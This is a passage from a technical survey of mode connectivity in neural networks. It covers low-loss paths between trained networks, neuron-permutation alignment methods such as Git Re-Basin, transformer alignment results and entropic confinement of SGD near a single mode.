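Changing a lower layer can affect everything above it, so the construction silences neurons from the top layer downwards, and the number of straight segments grows in proportion to the depth. In a network with three layers of weights, it takes six segments just to reach the halved version.

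A stronger assumption, noise stability, reduces the total to ten segments at any depth. It means that small random disturbances inside the network have little effect on later layers. Loss then stays low along the straight line from each network to a randomly thinned version of it. These two lines are the first and last segments of the path, and the other eight join the thinned versions. The upper bound on the loss barrier depends on several measured properties of the network and, if those stay constant, shrinks as one over the square root of the smallest layer width.

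Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the assumptions on two kinds of image classifier. Digit classifiers with three convolutional layers of 32 filters each, trained without dropout, were still fairly dropout stable, especially when more than half the filters remained. A variant of the construction, which passes through a much narrower network with at most six filters per layer, required removing only a fifth of the filters. Networks only a few filters wide reached low loss on this task.

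They also built a complete path between two VGG-11 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The loss stayed fairly low along this path, whereas on the straight line between the networks it reached 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%. Both networks had been trained with dropout, which encourages the required property. Networks trained without dropout behaved similarly except in the first few layers, so the explanation is less certain for them.

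Width helps explain why training produces dropout-stable solutions. Suppose a network's output is the average of m neurons' contributions, which have standard deviation σ. Keeping a random half of the neurons typically changes the average by about σ/√m, which is 1% of σ for 10,000 neurons. Shevchenko and Mondelli built on this effect in 2020. According to Zhao and colleagues, they extended the dropout argument to show that SGD solutions become better connected as networks get wider. In 2021, Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli weakened the dropout-stability assumption by allowing the smaller subnetworks to be optimised further, so these need not have low loss immediately after the other neurons are removed.

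### Two segments and a common centre

The paths found in experiments are often much simpler than a ten-segment path. In *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, Lin, Li and Wu (2024) explain this for a case where they can describe every global minimum. They use the same kind of student and teacher networks as Safran and Shamir, with m and M ReLU neurons respectively, but spread the inputs evenly over a sphere.

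At zero loss, each student neuron is either zero or a positive multiple of one teacher neuron, and the coefficients for each teacher neuron add up to 1. If m = M, the minima are M! isolated points, one for each ordering of the neurons. Adding one more student neuron is enough to connect them, by the same exchange as in the XOR network. Lin and colleagues prove that with at least 2M − 1 student neurons, any two minima can be joined by a path of at most four straight segments.

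A single straight line has zero loss only if no student neuron copies different teacher neurons at the two ends, though a neuron may be zero at one end. Two segments suffice if some intermediate minimum satisfies this condition with both endpoints. To build one, we need, for each teacher neuron, a student neuron that copies it in both networks. If the minima are chosen at random, a given student neuron copies a given teacher neuron in both with probability about 1/M², so a wide network is likely to contain such a student neuron for every teacher neuron. For a teacher with 10 neurons, Lin and colleagues' bound guarantees a two-segment path with 99% probability once the student has 708 neurons.

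The same argument works for more than two minima. A set of minima is star-shaped in their sense if some further minimum, the centre, has a zero-loss straight line to each of them. For k random minima, the chance that one neuron plays the same role in all of them is about 1/M^k, so the required width grows quickly with k. With M = 10, three minima need about 6,900 neurons for the same 99% guarantee. If each path from the centre may have one bend, kM neurons always suffice, which is 30 here.

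These probabilities assume that every global minimum is equally likely, but SGD tends to find minima in which only a few neurons matter. In an experiment with 512 student neurons and 4 teacher neurons, most student neurons were close to zero. Such neurons make straight connections easier, because a neuron that is zero at one end never causes a conflict. Lin and colleagues prove that, under a distribution that makes a fixed share of neurons zero, the shortest zero-loss path becomes almost as short as the straight line, and its relative excess length shrinks as 1/√m. Their experiments on digit images and CIFAR-10 support both the star shape and the short paths.

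All of this concerns global minima only, not the spurious ones that Safran and Shamir found for such networks.

### Solutions that AdamW and Muon can reach

A zero-loss path may pass through networks that a given training method would never produce. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, ask whether the solutions that a single optimiser can reach form a connected set. They compare AdamW, the standard optimiser for large models, with Muon, a newer one that updates each weight matrix as a whole.

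With weight decay λ, AdamW can converge only to solutions in which no weight is larger than 1/λ in absolute value, and Muon only to solutions in which no weight matrix stretches any vector by a factor of more than 1/λ. Even if all zero-loss solutions form one connected set, those within either limit could form several separate pieces, so the earlier theorems do not show that the solutions within these limits are connected.

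For networks with one hidden ReLU layer, Zhang and colleagues prove that each optimiser's solution set is connected if the layer is wide enough. The proof for Muon groups neurons by activation pattern, the set of training inputs on which a neuron is active. Two neurons with the same pattern and outgoing weights of the same sign can be merged without changing the outputs or exceeding the limit. If there are P possible patterns, merging leaves at most 2P neurons. At a width of 4P, at least half the neurons are then silent, which leaves enough room to rearrange the rest. A finite width also suffices for AdamW, but there is no simple formula for it.

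The required widths are enormous. For 50,000 inputs in general position, each consisting of 3,072 numbers, P is roughly 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. Even at large widths, whether the AdamW and Muon sets overlap depends on the data and on the two weight-decay settings.

In a narrow network, the two optimisers can end up in separate pieces of the zero-loss set. Zhang and colleagues use two hidden neurons without biases and training inputs that come in pairs, x and −x, all with non-zero targets. A neuron can be active on only one input of each pair, so each neuron must be active on a different one. For the neurons to exchange roles on a pair, each must pass through a point where it is inactive on both inputs. The other neuron is active on only one of them, so the network outputs 0 on the remaining input.

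With d pairs there are up to 2ᵈ ways to divide the inputs, and each gives a separate piece of the zero-loss set. Swapping the two neurons turns half of these pieces into the other half, so this symmetry explains only half of them. Zhang and colleagues construct a dataset and weight-decay settings for which AdamW and Muon find solutions in different pieces, and every path between those solutions reaches a loss of at least ½.

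They found no such separation in small GPT-2 language models. They used the model's symmetries to align two networks, then joined them with a path of two straight segments. For networks of about 30 million parameters trained with the same optimiser, the average barrier in validation loss along this path was between 0.01 and 0.06 on five text datasets, compared with 0.18 to 0.45 on a straight line after alignment. When one model was trained with AdamW and the other with Muon, the loss was 3.51 and 3.48 at the ends and at most 3.55 at the points they show along the path. However, each path leads to an aligned copy of the second network, not the network itself. Getting from the copy to the original can require reordering neurons, which isn't possible in the XOR network without a spare neuron.

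### Disconnected minima in wide networks

Spare neurons do not guarantee connectedness for every dataset. For any width h, Kuditipudi and colleagues construct training data that two ReLU neurons can fit exactly but for which a network with h neurons has disconnected global minima. Each input has h + 2 coordinates, and the answers are 0 or 1. On every training example, two formulas give the correct answer:

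- the ReLU of the first coordinate minus the ReLU of the second
- the sum of the ReLUs of the other h coordinates.

The first solution uses two neurons, one of them with a negative outgoing weight, and the second uses all h neurons with positive outgoing weights. Any path from the first to the second has a last point at which some outgoing weight is not positive. At that point at least one outgoing weight is zero and none is negative, so at most h − 1 neurons contribute, all with positive weights. By construction, no such network fits the data, so the loss there is above zero.

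The network is also overparametrised by the usual count, since with h = 100 it has 10,300 parameters and the construction needs only 306 examples. The construction is consistent with Nguyen's theorem, which would require 612 neurons for that many examples, and with the dropout theorem, because the second solution no longer fits the data exactly if any neuron is removed. With h + 2 neurons, we could write the second solution into the silent neurons of the first and shift the outgoing weights across at zero loss. But the construction then gives a different dataset for the wider network, so although every dataset has a sufficient width, no width is sufficient for all datasets. The construction does not address whether training would reach both solutions.

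The 2ˡ⁻¹ components that Zhao and colleagues count for square linear networks are separate for a different reason. Every weight matrix at a minimum is invertible, and its determinant can't change sign along a zero-loss path. Exchanging two neurons changes the sign, so if the layers have at least two neurons, reordering the neurons can always bring two minima into the same component. Freeman and Bruna prove that if a linear network's hidden layers are wider than its input or output, its sublevel sets are connected at every threshold and, with one hidden layer, stay connected under weight decay.

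Changing the architecture can help too. Take three layers with a single weight each, trained to map 1 to 1. The minima are the solutions of w₃w₂w₁ = 1, so w₁ and w₂ can be any non-zero numbers, and they determine w₃. The minima therefore have four components, one for each quadrant of the (w₁, w₂) plane. A skip connection adds the input of a group of layers to its output. If one bypasses the first two layers, the condition becomes

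w₃(w₂w₁ + 1) = 1.

Now w₁ and w₂ can be any numbers whose product is not −1. The two branches of the hyperbola w₁w₂ = −1 divide the rest of the plane into three pieces, one between the branches and one beyond each. The skip connection has merged two of the four components. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why networks with skip connections work well, but they prove the reduction only when each weight is a single number.

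### Required and actual widths

The table compares the theorems' requirements with the widths of networks used in experiments. The required widths are for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, unless a row gives another setting.

| Theorem or experiment | What it connects | Hidden width |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, leaky ReLU | All networks below any loss threshold | First layer at least 100,000 |
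| Nguyen's 2021 improvement | The same | First layer at least 50,001 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Muon | Zero-loss solutions within Muon's limit | Roughly 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ |
| Lin and colleagues, 10-neuron teacher | All global minima, by four segments | At least 19 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues, dropout stability | Networks that can lose half their neurons | No fixed minimum |
| Digit classifiers of Kuditipudi and colleagues | Trained networks, approximately | 32 filters |
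| Plain convolutional networks of Draxler and colleagues | Ten trained networks per architecture, with some rise in loss | 12–96 channels, then 256 neurons |

The outputs of a convolutional layer don't each count as a neuron in Nguyen's theorem, even though a layer with 96 channels produces 98,304 of them for a 32-by-32 image, close to the number of neurons required. All positions in a channel share the same weights, so their values can't change independently as the proof requires. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore treat a whole channel as one neuron. Nguyen also notes that the theorem does not directly apply to the convolutional networks in the 2018 experiments.

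The gap is larger for language models. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters on about 983 million tokens. If each predicted token counts as an example, a width of 2N would require about 2 billion neurons in one layer.

Only the dropout-stability theorem in the table could plausibly explain the paths between image classifiers of ordinary width. The strength of its guarantee depends on ε, which has to be measured for each trained network, and the theorem doesn't apply to solutions that are not dropout-stable.

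## Straight low-loss paths and the removal of symmetries

A straight path between two networks needs no training, because every point on it is a weighted average of the two networks' weights. Low loss along it therefore can't be a product of the search, as it can for a curved path, which has to be trained until its loss is low. If the whole line has low loss, averaging two good networks gives a third, which is useful for merging models.

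A drawback of this stricter test is that its result depends on which of many equivalent parameter settings represents each network. In the one-unit network, for example, a barrier separates (2, ½) from (½, 2), although both compute the same function. Multiplying a by 4 and dividing b by 4 at the second point moves it onto the first, which removes the barrier.

Reordering neurons matters in the same way. The two hidden neurons of the XOR network have incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If we average the network with a copy that swaps them, both neurons get incoming weights (0, 0) and the output is 0 on every input. The averaged network has a mean squared error of ½, although the two original networks have zero error.

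Two low-loss paths that share an endpoint can be joined into one longer low-loss path, but the joined path may not be straight even if both parts are. In the wedge model, two straight zero-loss segments can meet at a bend while the direct line between their far ends has high loss. Straight connections therefore have to be measured separately for each pair of networks.

### Runs that share a beginning

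Networks are easiest to connect when they share part of their training. Sagun and colleagues joined large-batch and small-batch solutions with a straight line, but the small-batch run began where the large-batch run ended. Their result therefore provides no evidence about networks trained from different random initialisations.

Frankle and colleagues varied the length of the shared history:

1. Train one network for k steps.
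2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, showing them the examples in different random orders.
4. Measure the error along the straight line between the results.

A small classifier of handwritten digits showed no barrier even with k = 0, when the copies shared only their random starting weights. To avoid a barrier, copies of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 had to share about the first 3% of training, and copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet about the first 20%. Seeing the examples in a different order was enough to put a barrier between copies that split earlier. When the copies split later, the order affected only where they ended up within one low-loss region.

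### The permutation conjecture

Networks with different random starts share no training, and differences in the order of their neurons may partly explain the high barriers between them. Two networks can learn similar features but assign them to different neurons, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated features, as in the XOR example.

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this is the main obstacle. As *Do We Really Need Permutations?* states the conjecture, if two trained networks A and B are wide enough, the barrier between A and some reordered copy of B is very probably small. The conjecture covers only the minima that SGD finds, and it does not imply that A is connected to B itself, since a path from the reordered copy back to B can require spare neurons.

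Testing the conjecture requires finding the right order for the neurons. A single layer of 512 neurons has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, so trying them all is impossible.

### Matching neurons by their weights

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa made the search practical in *Git Re-Basin* (2022). Their weight matching looks for the reordered copy of B that is closest to A. Reordering does not change the length of B's weight vector, so in

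‖A − π(B)‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2⟨A, π(B)⟩

only the last term depends on the order π. The closest copy is therefore the one with the largest dot product with A. Finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally hard, so the method handles one layer at a time, as Theus and colleagues describe:

1. Choose a layer and keep the order of all other layers fixed.
2. Score each pair of neurons, one from A and one from B, by the dot product of their incoming weights plus that of their outgoing weights.
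3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This is a standard assignment problem, which a computer solves quickly.
4. Reorder B's layer accordingly and move on to another layer. Repeat until nothing changes.

In the XOR example, all outgoing weights are 1. Two neurons with the same incoming weights score 2 + 1 = 3, and two with opposite incoming weights score −2 + 1 = −1. The correct pairing totals 6 and the wrong one −2, so the method undoes the exchange and removes the barrier.

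Weight matching needs no data. A related method, activation matching, runs both networks on the same examples and pairs the neurons whose outputs correlate most strongly.

With more than two networks, pairwise matches can be inconsistent. Matching A to B, B to C and C back to A may not return each neuron to its original place. Crisostomi's C²M³ method avoids this by mapping all the networks to one common order at once, without using any of them as the reference.

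Git Re-Basin achieved barriers near zero, but only under unusual conditions. According to *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, matching reduced the barrier enough on CIFAR-10 only when ResNet-20 was 32 times its normal width or VGG-16 was four times its normal width. Since the number of weights between two layers grows with the square of the width, the wide ResNet-20 has about a thousand times as many weights as the normal one. Kiss and colleagues also found that large barriers remained after matching networks at one and two times the normal width. The usual explanation is that wider networks have more possible neuron orderings to choose from.

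### Variance collapse and its repair

Kiss and colleagues note that Git Re-Basin also required layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer separately for each input. In other networks, part of the barrier comes from variance collapse, a statistical effect that Jordan and colleagues identified and named in 2022.

Suppose two matched neurons have outputs with the same variance σ² and correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

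σ²(1 + ρ)/2,

which is less than σ² unless the match is perfect. With ρ = 0.5, a quarter of the variance is lost. Neurons in an averaged network behave roughly like such averages, and each layer also receives a weakened signal from the one below. If each of 20 layers kept 75% of the variance it received, only 0.3% would be left at the end. The output would then hardly depend on the input.

Layer normalisation corrects the scale automatically. Batch normalisation does so only after the stored means and spreads have been recomputed for the averaged network, as they must be on curved paths. For networks without normalisation, Jordan and colleagues rescale and shift each neuron's signal so that its mean and spread match the average of those in the two original networks. These corrections extended the results of Git Re-Basin to networks with batch normalisation and networks without any normalisation.

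The repair slightly changes what the experiment shows, because rescaling in a network without normalisation is equivalent to changing the weights. The repaired networks therefore do not lie exactly on the straight line. They form a nearby path that can be computed using only simple statistics, without training.

### Aligning transformers

Reordering alone leaves high barriers between transformers. Theus and colleagues therefore also use rotations, invertible maps and a fourth class of symmetries, semi-permutations, which can split one ReLU neuron or attention head into several weaker copies. Their version of weight matching first uses an exact formula to find the single rotation of the residual stream that brings B's weights closest to A's. It pairs attention heads by comparing the query–key and value–output products, which the invertible maps inside a head do not change. It then matches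 the feed-forward neurons as before.

The next step trains the alignment on the loss. It averages A with the aligned copy of B, giving each a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, measures the loss of the average on a batch of data, and adjusts the rotation and the orders to reduce that loss. These adjustments change the function of the average but not the function of B.

Li and Shen apply such transformations to both networks at once. They keep the orders from weight matching and train the rotation, an overall scale and the invertible maps in the attention heads. In principle, transforming both networks cannot give a lower barrier than transforming one, because any change common to both moves the whole line without altering the loss at any point on it. But it makes the training easier, and for Pythia-160M the barrier fell from 0.27 to 0.18. Reported barriers are therefore upper bounds, which a better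 search might lower.

The table gives the loss barriers from both groups. The first two rows are for small models that Theus and colleagues trained themselves, and the others are for public models that Li and Shen aligned.

| Network and dataset | No alignment | Weight matching | Trained, one network | Trained, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 | – |
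| Small GPT-2, BookCorpus | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 | – |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M, WikiText | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B, WikiText | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B, WikiText | 3.74 | – | – | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B, WikiText | 8.10 | – | – | 1.53 |

For the small vision transformer, replacing the rotation with a reordering left a barrier of 0.45 even after training on the loss, so the larger class of symmetries matters.

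Language-model barriers are easier to judge as perplexities. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a barrier of B multiplies it by eᴮ. A barrier of 0.18 raises perplexity by about 20%. Pythia-160M's perplexity was 71 and 65 at the two ends and 82 at the worst point measured, where it had reached about 36,000 before alignment. The small GPT-2's barrier of 0.41 raises perplexity by 51%, which is low only compared with the barrier of 4.35 before alignment. For OLMo-7B, perplexity rises from about 11 at the ends to 52 in the middle, so the two OLMo models are not linearly connected in any useful sense. ViT-Large's accuracy falls from 86% and 83% at the ends to 69% at the worst point.

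Size alone does not explain why OLMo-7B is so much harder to connect, since Pythia-6.9B is almost as large. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialisation and the course of training may all contribute. The two Pythia models in each pair trained on the same text collection, one of them on a version with duplicates removed. Two models with 1.8 billion parameters that trained on different collections had a barrier of 0.55 after alignment, three times that of Pythia-6.9B. Li and Shen do not report whether the paired Pythia models started from the same random weights. If they did, some of their closeness could come from this, though a shared start alone did not remove the barrier.

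### Wide networks without any matching

The networks in the Git Re-Basin experiments were so wide that width itself might have lowered the barriers. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* tested this by averaging independently trained networks without reordering their neurons. The table gives the drop in test accuracy at the midpoint, in percentage points, for networks 16 or 32 times the normal width.

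| Network and dataset | No reordering | After weight matching |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Weight matching made the average worse in three of the four cases. The ranking is uncertain because each figure is an average over only three pairs and the spread is large, but matching was clearly not necessary. Randomly reordering one network's neurons did no harm.

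The proposed explanation is that the two networks hardly interfere with each other. In very wide networks with strong weight decay, most neurons barely respond to any input, and the few active neurons of A are mostly different from those of B. Applying one network's weights to the other's signals gives almost nothing. The averaged network therefore contains A and B side by side, each at reduced strength. In a network with L layers and no biases, the output at the midpoint is

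(½)ᴸ (f_A + f_B),

where f_A and f_B are the outputs of the two networks. This predicts the same classes as an ensemble, which averages the outputs of two separate networks, but the logits are too small. With four layers, they are an eighth of the ensemble's.

Small logits make predictions unconfident and the loss high. The loss barrier approaches zero only after the logits at each point are multiplied by a suitable constant. This amounts to scaling up the last layer, so, like the repair by Jordan and colleagues, it moves the networks off the straight line. The scaling doesn't affect the accuracy figures.

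One network soon dominates the combined output as the path moves away from the midpoint. At a fraction α of the way from A to B, B's share of the output is αᴸ/(αᴸ + (1 − α)ᴸ), where L is the number of layers. At α = 0.6, this share is 84% with four layers and over 99.9% with 20.

This mechanism depends on strong weight decay. The main experiments used 0.003, and large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 at 0.0001. Kiss and colleagues used 0.0001, so matching still has a role at common settings. The results make a low barrier weaker evidence that two networks have matching features, because networks that use different neurons can also average well. They don't contradict the permutation conjecture, which only requires that some ordering of the neurons works, including the existing one.

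### Giving neurons fixed roles

Another approach is to build networks whose neurons are not interchangeable. One can fix some of each neuron's incoming weights at values that differ between neurons and train only the rest. Any reordering of the neurons then changes the function, so if symmetry were the only obstacle, independent runs should be linearly connected without first matching their neurons.

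Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, show that formally removing the symmetries is not enough to remove the barriers. When they fixed the chosen weights at zero, the barriers remained high. When they used large random values instead, the barrier disappeared for fully connected networks on MNIST and shrank for ResNets on CIFAR-10. Reordering still reduced the barrier for networks with weights fixed at zero, about as well as for standard networks, even though the zeros formally remove the reordering symmetry.

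The reason lies in the data. Suppose two neurons receive two signals, s and t. The first neuron receives s at full strength and t at strength ε, and the second receives them the other way round. The first neuron needs a weight of 1/ε to respond to t as strongly as it responds to s with a weight of 1. If ε is 0.01, weight decay penalises the larger weight so heavily that the first neuron learns to respond to s in every run. If ε is close to 1, the penalty is almost the same whichever neuron responds to which signal, and the assignment varies from run to run. In images, neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a neuron that does not receive one pixel can use another.

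Bürgin and colleagues call neurons identifiable if they take the same roles in independent runs. They measure how much larger the weights must become for two neurons to exchange roles, and prove that large fixed weights make this increase large unless the data vary in few dimensions. In an experiment with 64 neurons and large fixed weights, training accuracy at the midpoint between two networks fell by 46 percentage points with 2-dimensional data, by 16 with 8 dimensions and by 6 with 32. Each figure comes from two pairs of networks.

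They also prove that a ReLU layer is nearly linear along the line when its fixed weights are much larger than its trained ones. Hardly any neurons then switch on or off between the two networks, so averaging the weights nearly averages the outputs. But a network that training can change so little can also learn less.

Identifiability can thus give a straight path, but it isn't necessary for one. The random reordering showed that the very wide networks with strong weight decay have no fixed roles, yet they can still be averaged.

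### Whether alignment reveals a path or creates one

A low-loss line from one network to an aligned copy of another is a real feature of the loss surface, just as a low-loss curve is. It is harder to tell whether the line exists because the two networks learned similar things or because the search for an alignment had enough freedom to connect almost any pair.

Weight matching is the cleaner test because it uses neither data nor the loss. The small rise in test accuracy that Kiss and colleagues found near the ends of matched lines supports the first reading. They named the rise BUMP, for "Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak", and checked whether it depends on the target of the step. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after a small step from one ResNet-20 at three widths.

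| Target of the step | 4× width | 8× width | 16× width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second trained network, matched | +0.05 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| Second trained network, not matched | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Random point at the same distance as the matched network | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Matched network with about half its weight differences reversed | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Only the step towards the matched network improves accuracy, so the matching must have captured something that the two networks share. When the improved network corrected a mistake, its new answer agreed with the other network's about as often as with an unrelated third network's, so it does not simply adopt the other network's answers. It is still unknown why accuracy rises.

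For alignments trained on the loss, the evidence is mixed. Theus and colleagues found that this training left the orders from weight matching essentially unchanged and mostly adjusted the rotation. The angles of the additional rotation ranged up to 45 degrees, which is enough to move a vector by about three quarters of its length, although they call the adjustments minor. The starting point had a clearer effect. When training started from weight matching, the barrier between small vision transformers disappeared within one or two passes over the data, whereas without weight matching a barrier remained after 15 passes. If the search could connect any two networks, it should depend less on where it starts.

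In the large public models, by contrast, weight matching hardly lowered the barriers, so nearly the whole reduction came from training on the loss. For Pythia-160M, Li and Shen used about 400 million tokens of WikiText for this training, and the rotation and the value–output maps alone give each network about 880,000 adjustable numbers. Adjusting these numbers cannot change what the networks at the ends of the line compute, but it can improve every network in between.

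The perplexities along the line suggest that they do. A tenth of the way between the aligned Pythia-6.9B models, perplexity on WikiText falls from 13.2 to 9.7. Before alignment, it rose from 13.4 to 16.2 over the same distance. BUMP could account for some of this fall, but a more direct explanation is that training the alignment on WikiText also adapts the networks between the ends to WikiText, since Pythia trained on a much broader collection of text. The ViT-Large results support this explanation. That alignment used images that both networks had already trained on, and accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points a tenth of the way from either end.

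This adaptation makes the reported barriers look too low, because the standard formula compares the worst point on the line with the endpoints, which were not adapted. For Pythia-6.9B, perplexity at the worst point is 15.7, which is 62% higher than the 9.7 at the best point. A fairer baseline would be two endpoints also trained on WikiText. The low loss carries over poorly to other tasks. On PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, the merged Pythia-1B scored 56%, compared with 71% for an original model.

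Some methods give up the exact symmetry. Soft permutations, which Theus and colleagues also tried, let a neuron match a blend of several others. They often lower the loss at the midpoint of the line, but they generally change the function computed by the aligned network, so the line no longer leads to an equivalent copy of the second network.

For small networks, weight matching and the failure of searches without it suggest that alignment mostly reveals an existing similarity. For the large language models, the low barriers seem to result partly from further training. A control experiment could separate the two effects by training the same kind of alignment between two networks that have little in common, such as a language model and a copy trained on unrelated text, and measuring how far the barrier falls. Neither Theus and colleagues nor Li and Shen report such a control.

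## Why training stays put although low-loss paths exist

In practice, an SGD run settles in one low-loss region, even though it could in principle continue along low-loss paths to other modes. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, attribute this to noise and curvature together: the valley around a low-loss path is narrower in the middle than at the ends, and noise pushes networks out of the narrow part.

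A network's weights keep moving after its performance has converged. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (*The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, 2021) trained five standard image classifiers, already trained on ImageNet, for 10 more epochs. Although performance had converged, the steps did not get shorter, and the squared distance from the starting point grew as a power of the number of steps. Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (*Comparing Dynamics*, 2018) likewise found that overparametrised networks diffuse along the bottom of the loss surface late in training, apparently without crossing barriers. Kerr Winter and Janssen (*Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, 2024) looked for caging, the trapping of particles in a small neighbourhood that is typical of glasses, and saw none. These findings leave open why the movement does not lead to other modes.

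Training may stay near one mode partly because there are so many dimensions. In a random walk through 11 million dimensions, with equal noise in all of them, the displacement along any one chosen direction is typically about 1/3,300 of the total displacement. So even if nothing held it back, a network that had diffused as far as the distance to another mode would typically have moved only about 0.03% of the way towards it. Di Carlo and colleagues argue that there is also a force along the path.

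### How noise turns curvature into a force

Their toy model is a valley whose floor runs along y, with loss

L(x, y) = ½ g(y)x².

The loss is zero everywhere on the floor, where x = 0, and g(y) > 0 is the curvature across the valley. A network moves downhill while random noise of temperature T pushes it in both directions. For SGD, T is roughly proportional to η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. The force along the valley follows in four steps:

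1. At a fixed y, the noise keeps x fluctuating around 0 with variance T/g(y).
2. The slope of the loss along y is ½g′(y)x². This is zero on the floor but not beside it, where the noise keeps the network.
3. If x fluctuates much faster than y changes, we can replace x² with its average, T/g(y). The average force along y is then −½T g′(y)/g(y).
4. A loss of (T/2) ln g(y) would exert exactly this force.

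The network therefore drifts towards smaller g, and in the long run the probability of finding it at y is proportional to 1/√g(y). Di Carlo and colleagues give the effective loss as T ln g(y) because they lose a factor of ½ when averaging. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep the factor in their analysis of a similar valley in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*. The factor does not affect the direction of the force.

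This force pulls the network toward flatter places because they have more room, not because they have lower loss, so physicists call it entropic. Even the average loss added by the noise is the same everywhere, since ½g(y)x² averages T/2 at every y.

For example, let g(y) = 1 + 99 sin²(πy), which rises from 1 at y = 0 to 100 at y = ½ and returns to 1 at y = 1. The entropic barrier in the middle is (T/2) ln 100, or about 2.3T. The network spends a tenth as much time near the middle as in an equally long stretch near either end, so one steep direction barely confines it. But a network has many steep directions, and their contributions add up. If the curvature only doubles in each of 100 directions, the barrier is about 35T, and the probability of finding the network near the middle falls by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

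### Networks released on a low-loss path

To look for such barriers, Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNet-16-4 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and connected the trained networks with paths found by AutoNEB. The loss fell a little between the first and second pivots of a path and then stayed about constant. The largest Hessian eigenvalue and the trace (the sum of all eigenvalues) kept rising towards the interior of the path. Both measures depend on the scale of the weights, but they are the relevant ones here because SGD updates the weights themselves.

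They then placed networks on a path and continued training. Ordinary SGD soon leaves the path, so they moved each network back to the nearest point on it after every 15 steps. Moving it back after every step would have removed the fluctuations across the valley that produce the force. The networks drifted back to the nearer endpoint, although the loss there was slightly higher than in the interior of the path. Networks that started farther from that endpoint took longer to reach it.

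Smaller batches and larger learning rates made the drift faster. Di Carlo and colleagues measured time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and on that scale an ordinary downhill force would produce about the same speed at every setting. The differences are therefore good evidence that noise causes the drift. However, the toy model predicts a return time proportional to the batch size, whereas the measured time grew roughly exponentially with batch size. The slope of the loss may explain this mismatch, since it opposes the drift and matters more as the noise weakens.

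The experiment shows a force along the path, but because it repeatedly projects the network back onto the path, it can't show whether this force would confine a network that is free to leave. The result also depends on the choice of path. AutoNEB lowers the loss without regard to curvature, so a flatter route may exist between the same networks. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) describes a way to look for one by training the curve to minimise the worst loss within a small distance ρ of each point, averaged along the curve. Like a loss barrier, an entropic barrier measured on one path is only an upper bound on the lowest barrier between two modes.

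AutoNEB trains the interior of a path differently from its endpoints, which alone could make the interior sharper. Straight lines between runs that share their first k epochs avoid this problem because the points between the endpoints are not trained. Di Carlo and colleagues also found a bump in curvature along these lines for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. As k increased, the loss barrier shrank quickly, while the curvature bump lasted longer. ResNets with 20 and 110 layers behaved similarly on CIFAR-100.

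They conclude that entropic barriers matter relatively more late in training. They compared the ratio of the highest to the lowest value on each line, which was larger for the loss at small k and larger for the curvature at large k. We cannot tell from these ratios which barrier is higher. Doubling the curvature in one direction contributes only 0.35T, so its importance depends on the temperature and on how many directions share the increase.

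### Slow drift along a set of minima

An older line of theory studies the same mechanism on curved sets of minima, mostly for training with label noise, which adds a fresh random error to the training answer at every step. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, prove which zero-error parameter settings attract this kind of training. They are the local minima, within the zero-error set, of

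(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ; θ)‖²,

the mean squared length of the gradient of the network's output. If the loss is half the squared error, this quantity equals the trace of the Hessian at zero loss, because only the Gauss-Newton term remains there.

The drift can be calculated exactly for the one-unit network with loss ½(ab − 1)². Suppose the label noise is +δ or −δ, and e is the resulting error, ab − 1 plus the noise. One training step with learning rate η replaces a with a − ηeb and b with b − ηea, which multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²e².

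Without label noise, e falls to zero as the network reaches the hyperbola ab = 1, so a² − b² stops changing and the network stays where it arrived. With label noise, e² remains close to δ², and a² − b² keeps shrinking towards zero. On the positive branch, the network ends up around (1, 1), where the trace a² + b² has its lowest value on the hyperbola. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, a deviation from the valley floor near (2, ½) halves in about 16 steps, but a² − b² takes about 27,000 steps to halve. Halving the learning rate quadruples the time a² − b² takes to halve.

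*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) proves a general version for very small learning rates η and minima that form a manifold. Over about η⁻² steps, label noise moves the network along the manifold in the direction that lowers the trace fastest. Blanc and colleagues had covered only about η^−1.6 steps, during which the network moves a distance of order η^0.4, which vanishes as η goes to zero.

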